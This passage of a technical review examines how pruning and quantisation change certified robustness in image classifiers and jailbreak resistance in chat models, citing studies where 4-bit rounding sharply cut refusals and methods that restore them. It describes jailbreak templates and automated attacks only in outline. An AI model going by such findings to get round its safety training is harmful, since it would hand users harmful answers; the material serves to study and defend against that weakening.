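| Certified | None | 100% | 54.1% | – | 43.0% |
| Certified | Smallest weights | 13% of weights | 61.0% | – | 50.1% |
| Certified | Smallest weights, with stability penalty | 21% of weights | 62.2% | – | 51.2% |

With adversarial training, removing the smallest weights raised certified accuracy by 22 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 13. Verifying the dense network took an average of 279 seconds per image, close to the time limit, so the verifier must have run out of time on most images. The average for the pruned network was 135 seconds, so the gain in certified accuracy is mostly evidence that pruning made the network easier to verify.

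Li and colleagues found that the share of unstable ReLUs generally fell as sparsity rose. But they point out that a network with only stable ReLUs would be a linear function and could not classify as well.

The results for certified training are more favourable. Clean and certified accuracy both rose by about seven points, and verification time barely changed, so timeouts don't explain the gain. Much of the rise in certified accuracy may come from better classification overall, because the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify rose only from 79% to 82%.

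Even this result doesn't prove that more images had wide margins, because the possible ranges overlap. The dense network's robust accuracy could be anywhere between 43.0% and 54.1%, and the pruned network's between 50.1% and 61.0%. The lower bound also depends on the verifier. For the pruned network, β-CROWN gave 50.1%, interval bounds alone gave 47.2%, and CROWN, an earlier method, gave 43.6%. This 6.5-point spread is almost as large as the 7.1-point gain from pruning.

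Li and colleagues tested only 200 images and reported the sparsity with the best certified accuracy on those same images, which biases the gain upwards. At 8/255, removing the smallest weights raised certified accuracy by half a point, or one image. Their version of the stability penalty, which penalises important channels less, raised it by 2.2 points.

If a pruned network's certified accuracy exceeded its dense parent's accuracy under attack, the pruned network would be provably more robust than its parent. None of the adversarially trained networks comes close to meeting this condition, and Li and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack for the networks with certified training.

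### Removing weights from a certified network

Sehwag and colleagues, who later developed HYDRA, had already separated the effect of removing weights from that of retraining. In *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2019), they started with networks that had undergone certified training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and removed the smallest weights. When they retrained, they did so for five epochs after each of 40 pruning steps. Their main convolutional network had 51.0% certified accuracy before pruning. The table shows what remained:

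| Weights removed | No retraining | Ordinary retraining | Certified retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 6.5% | 51.0% |
| 75% | 34.2% | 2.1% | 48.6% |
| 90% | 13.5% | 2.0% | 45.5% |

Removing half the weights without retraining slightly lowered certified accuracy, although it should have narrowed many intervals. In a second network, certified accuracy rose from 42.3% to 42.5%, too little to matter. With 90% of its weights removed and no retraining, the main network classified at about chance level.

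Even without pruning, five epochs of ordinary retraining reduced the dense network's certified accuracy from 51% to 6.5%. With certified retraining at tenfold compression, the two networks kept 89% and 81% of their original certified accuracy, which gives the 85.0% average that Sehwag and colleagues report. Removing whole filters reduced certified accuracy more, leaving the main network with 35.5% at the same compression.

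These losses need not contradict *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a study of agents that control simulated robots. Under its theorem, pruning alone can only improve certified robustness, but this guarantee covers how strongly the agent can react to a changed input, not how well it does its task. In the experiments, one robot's robustness rose until about 40% pruning, and another's collapsed beyond 50%. According to the paper, further training can also enlarge the weights and undo the improvement.

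Other methods build the guarantee into compression. *VNN* (2023) makes a trained network sparse under explicit robustness constraints, and reports networks up to 46 times more "verification-friendly" on MNIST than those pruned by weight size. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, aim to preserve guarantees under compression, which they say existing methods often weaken. They average the training loss over a dense network and its pruned versions, so that one set of weights works at several sparsities. For quantisation, they train against the worst small change to the weights, because rounding moves each weight by at most half a step. They report better clean and certified accuracy than existing methods in most of their tests.

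Pruning can also help to verify the original network, even if it widens no margins. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the earlier rule that a logit margin changes by at most twice the largest change in any score. The pruned network is easier to analyse, and if it has a proven margin above that amount everywhere within the limit, the original is robust too.

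### Proofs for quantised networks

A robustness proof for a full-precision network may not hold after quantisation, because rounding can change the scores by more than the proven logit margin allows. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 demonstration that networks proven robust can become vulnerable once quantised.

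The verifier therefore has to model the rounding. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so interval bound propagation can round both ends of each interval. This can shrink an interval to a single value or widen it, as with the perturbations described earlier.

Lechner and colleagues trained networks with 8-bit weights and activations to have good bounds of this kind, using straight-through gradient estimates. To complete more proofs, their verifier splits an interval in two whenever it can neither certify it nor find an adversarial example in it. The splitting always terminates because a quantised network has a finite number of possible inputs. With perturbations limited to four integer pixel steps, certified accuracy was 95.6% on MNIST and 59.8% on FashionMNIST. The best earlier results for quantised networks were 53% and 36%, but those came from different networks.

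The method worked poorly on CIFAR-10. One setting gave 83.1% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy, while another gave 39.6% clean accuracy and 20.6% certified accuracy at the same limit. Lechner and colleagues found that many interval endpoints reached the limits of the quantisation range, where the gradient is zero and training stalls. They didn't train a matching full-precision network, so the experiments don't show whether quantisation changed the margins.

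Another approach is to bound the difference between the original and quantised networks' outputs. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) does this with zonotopes, shapes that represent how several neurons depend on the same input. In Xiao and colleagues' two-neuron example, a zonotope would give the exact output of 4. On ACAS Xu, a benchmark of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the more precise version of the zonotope method gave error bounds 70–85% narrower on average than an earlier method's for the two smallest input regions. The earlier method gave narrower bounds for larger regions.

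## Compressed language models under adversarial prompts

Language models now often run with 8 or 4 bits per weight. Kadadekar (2026) notes in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* that post-training quantisation is now part of the default way to run them locally or on a tight budget. Many of these models have had safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training and obtains the harmful answer. People write some jailbreaks by hand and use programs to search for others.

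The input margin has no direct counterpart for language models. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can replace a token but can't change it by a small amount such as 8/255, as with a pixel. A jailbreak may also rewrite most of the prompt as long as it still asks for the same thing, so there is no agreed limit on the size of the change. Rounding can absorb a faint change to an image, but it is unlikely to absorb the replacement of even one token, because that changes the network's input much more.

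Language models are also retrained less often after compression than image models are. Retraining a model with billions of weights takes a lot of compute, so engineers often prune or round the weights in a single pass and then use the model as it is. Any change in behaviour in experiments on these models comes from the compression alone, whereas most of the image studies mix the effects of compression and retraining.

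### What a refusal rate measures

Researchers usually report either the refusal rate on harmful requests or the attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtain a harmful answer. A model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score on either measure. A compressed model's refusal rate can rise because it resists jailbreaks better, understands fewer prompts, or refuses more prompts of all kinds.

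A good test therefore includes harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes benchmarks made of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace unnecessary refusals to safety training. The harmful requests used in training also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to refuse in response to those as well. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), a study of pruning, tests models on 300 harmful questions and 1,500 ordinary ones.

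Measured robustness also depends on how answers are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that one type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by keyword search, but only 2.7% when judged by a language model. Keyword searches typically count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it is useless to the attacker. The paper also found that repeated attempts could obtain unsafe answers after an initial refusal, so a test with one attempt per prompt can overstate robustness, as a weak attack does on images.

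### Pruning attention layers

The main positive result comes from *Pruning for Protection* by Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024). They pruned three chat models with 7 billion parameters each: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers, which control how tokens draw information from one another, and did not retrain the models.

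They chose the weights with Wanda, a method that scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of its input,

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|_2,$$

where $X_j$ holds the values of input $j$ over a sample of text. A weight of 0.1 on an input with norm 50 scores 5, while a weight of 0.5 on an input with norm 2 scores 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 first, but Wanda removes the 0.5.

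Hasan and colleagues wrote 225 harmful tasks and put each into ten jailbreak templates, which gave 2,250 prompts. LLaMA-2 Chat refused more of these prompts as sparsity rose to 20%, with a reported average increase of 8.5% in its refusal rate. At 30% it refused fewer than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all. LLaMA-2 Chat had the most safety training of the three, so pruning seems to have strengthened refusals only where training had already established them.

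Weaker ability doesn't obviously explain the pruned models' greater resistance to jailbreaks. At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-2 Chat's score fell only from 48.3% to 47.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 19.7% to 18.2% on school mathematics problems. Hasan and colleagues also counted irrelevant or incorrect answers as successful jailbreaks, so a pruned model couldn't seem more resistant by answering badly, although it could by refusing prompts it no longer understood.

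The results are less convincing on other prompts. The unpruned LLaMA-2 Chat already refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts that put harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, into the same templates. Pruning 20% of the weights added seven refusals. An automated attack succeeded on four of ten requests against the unpruned model, five at 10% sparsity, four at 20%, none at 30% and four at 40%. Hasan and colleagues call the result at 30% statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives about 0.09 before any correction for the four comparisons they made.

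### Does pruning make a model less distractible?

Hasan and colleagues propose that pruning acts as a regulariser, so that the model depends less on quirks of its training data and handles unusual prompts better. They offer three kinds of evidence.

One measurement was the share of attention within each prompt that went from the harmful task's tokens to other tokens of that task rather than to the surrounding template. This share peaked at 20% sparsity, as did the refusal rate. The match suggests that the two are related, but it rests on four levels of sparsity in one model, and pruning could have changed both independently.

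Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model. The jailbreak templates had higher perplexity under the pruned model than under the original, even for tasks that had about the same perplexity under both models without a template. This does not show that the higher perplexity leads to refusals.

The remaining evidence comes from linear regression, where removing 30% of the weights with Wanda often lowered the error on new data when the inputs were strongly correlated. The effect was small and depended on the noise. With 20 inputs, the error fell from 1.48 to 1.45 with little noise and rose from 2.50 to 2.56 with more noise.

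Putting harmless tasks into the same ten templates would test the explanation better. If the pruned model identifies the task despite the template, it should still answer these prompts. If it refuses because the template is unusual, or because its attention is now concentrated on alarming words, it should refuse more of them than the original model does. Hasan and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests, so their results are consistent with either explanation.

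### Heavier pruning and moderate rounding

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, reached a much less favourable view of pruning. They compressed three models with 13 billion parameters and scored them from 0 to 100 on MMLU and on eight aspects of trustworthiness. They pruned half the weights, keeping two of every four in a row, a pattern that suitable hardware can run faster. The table gives changes in points for LLaMA-2 13B Chat. The last row is a separately trained, uncompressed model:

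| Model | MMLU | Adversarial text | Ethics | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights removed | −19.2 | +9.0 | −40.2 | −31.6 |
| Pruned with SparseGPT | −13.3 | +3.1 | −14.8 | −10.2 |
| Pruned with Wanda | −17.9 | +2.4 | −31.8 | −31.7 |
| Rounded to 8 bits with AWQ | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | −6.4 | +9.1 | −5.5 | −1.1 |

The adversarial text score measures accuracy on sentences altered to mislead a classifier. All three pruning methods raised it, and refusals can't explain the gain because a refusal counts as a wrong answer in this test. But the 7-billion-parameter model scored as high as the best pruned one and lost much less on the other measures, so smaller models can do better on these sentences without pruning.

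Hong and colleagues note the similarity to Hasan and colleagues' finding. The two studies are compatible, because removing half the weights throughout a model is far more drastic than removing a fifth of the weights in its attention layers.

Rounding did much less damage. At 4 bits, LLaMA-2 13B Chat stayed within five points of the original on every measure or improved on it. With GPTQ, a common rounding method, its score for recognising immoral actions rose from 54.1 to 76.3. At 3 bits, however, the same method lowered the toxicity score by about 50 points but MMLU by only about 8. The 3-bit model responded to 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10–60% for the models with more bits, and did not follow the instruction to avoid toxic content. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming worse at following instructions in general.

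In the fairness test, the 8-bit model appeared to treat men and women more fairly when predicting incomes, but only because it refused to answer more than half the time.

### Refusals after quantisation

Kadadekar's preprint of June 2026 found much larger losses at 4 bits. It covers 51 combinations of model and number format, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the change in refusals of plainly worded harmful requests, in percentage points, and then the change in BERTScore, a measure of how closely an answer matches a reference text:

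| Model | AWQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 / +8.3 | −68.2 / +8.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 / −0.8 | −20.9 / 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −15.9 / −1.5 | −12.3 / −0.3 |
| Phi-2 | – | −55.5 / +3.2 |

An engineer who checked only the quality of ordinary answers would have approved all seven. Similarly, when image classifiers are over-pruned, their robustness collapses while their clean accuracy still looks fine.

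The number of bits alone doesn't explain the losses. Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, changed the refusal rate by less than three points in all six models tested. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) also found that no single method was best at 4 bits. Model size may matter too, since Llama 3.2 1B lost far more than the 3B version, and Hong and colleagues used 13-billion-parameter models.

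Kadadekar looked for a cause inside the models. The direction in the activations that separates refusing from complying hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original in every case. Neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest, but this didn't predict which models lost their refusals. The tests included no harmless requests, so some of these models may also have stopped wrongly refusing those.

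### Restoring refusals by retraining

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, studied methods that adjust a model during or after rounding. They used only harmless conversations for this adjustment and then measured attack success on LLaMA-2 7B Chat, which was 0.3% before quantisation:

| Bits per weight | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% | 1.6% |
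| 4 | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% | 12.4% |

Most of the jump from 0.3% probably comes from the additional training rather than from quantisation, which Chen and colleagues blame for the increase. In the first two rows, going from 8 to 4 bits makes the rounding step about sixteen times larger, yet attack success rises by less than two points. Li and colleagues' robust image classifier also lost its robustness after retraining on ordinary images, even at full precision. A full-precision copy of LLaMA-2 trained on the same conversations would settle the question, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

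They also tested AWQ, which involves no such training, with an attack that changes how the model samples words. Under one setting, the attack success rate rose from 25.1% to 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits. The rounding itself must be responsible, although it is odd that 8-bit quantisation raised the rate almost as much as 4-bit, given that Hong and colleagues found almost no change with 8-bit AWQ.

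Chen and colleagues propose Q-resafe, which gives the same prompts to the original and the quantised model, then trains the quantised one to prefer the original's answers to its own. It changes only the weights that matter most for safety, which it finds by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the loss. On a 4-bit model, this reduced the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8%.

Training only selected weights mainly saves time. On a model quantised with QLoRA, training every weight with the same kind of preference loss gave the same 2.4% attack success rate as Q-resafe, but took 3.8 GPU hours instead of 1.2. For AWQ, Chen and colleagues kept the critical weights at 16 bits without any training, which brought attack success back to the original model's level. By default, they treat 60% of weights as critical. If they did so here, the model would use about 11 bits per weight on average,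 losing most of the compression.

Scores for ordinary conversation stayed close to the original model's, so the repaired models can't be refusing everything. Chen and colleagues report no separate test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, where extra refusals would be most likely.

### Pruning aimed at harmful answers

Some recent methods prune a model to stop harmful answers. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) tested one such method on Mistral-7B against four automated attacks. Pruning without retraining lowered the attacks' success rates from 45.7–54.0% to 0.7–21.8%. A rival defence that adds long safety instructions to the prompt stopped three of the attacks almost completely, but made the model refuse many harmless requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning also made answers less harmful under five other families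 of attack.

These results resemble HYDRA's search for a mask that makes an ordinary image classifier robust. They show that removing the right weights can change a model's behaviour, but they provide little evidence about the effects of pruning only to save memory.

### The gap between the two highest scores

In *HiFA4*, a Huawei preprint from July 2026, Dong, Li and colleagues measured margins directly. A language model scores every possible next token, and on a multiple-choice question the margin between the two highest scores shows how clearly one answer wins. They rounded only the attention calculations to 4 bits and left the model's weights unchanged. They compared a 16-bit version, a direct 4-bit version and their own corrected 4-bit version, using only questions that all three answered correctly.

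Direct rounding noticeably narrowed the gap on both plotted question sets. The corrected version restored almost all of it on one set and much of it on the other. The results are graphed without averages, so the size of the effect is hard to judge, but the comparison shows that rounding can weaken a model's preference for the right answer before any answer changes.

Random errors alone would cause some narrowing, because the strongest rival is whichever wrong answer scores highest after rounding, and a wrong answer is more likely to score highest when the errors favour it. The direct version also had a systematic error. In the first layer of Qwen3-8B, the rounded attention weights typically added up to about 6% less than the total the calculation divided them by, which shrank the layer's output. The corrected version divides by the sum of the rounded weights instead. It also rescales unusually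 large values before rounding, so that they don't make the rounding coarser for the other values.

On MMLU, direct rounding changed 16.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers and made 1,071 correct answers wrong. These corrections reduced those figures to 8.2% and 465.

Dong and colleagues treat the gap as a proxy for robustness, but it is a margin in the logits, not in the input, and they tested no adversarial prompts. For jailbreaks, it would be more relevant to measure the gap between tokens that start a refusal and tokens that start an answer, at the beginning of a reply to a harmful request. Kadadekar did something similar by measuring how much quantisation changed a model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply. The change was no different in models that lost their refusals than in those that kept them.
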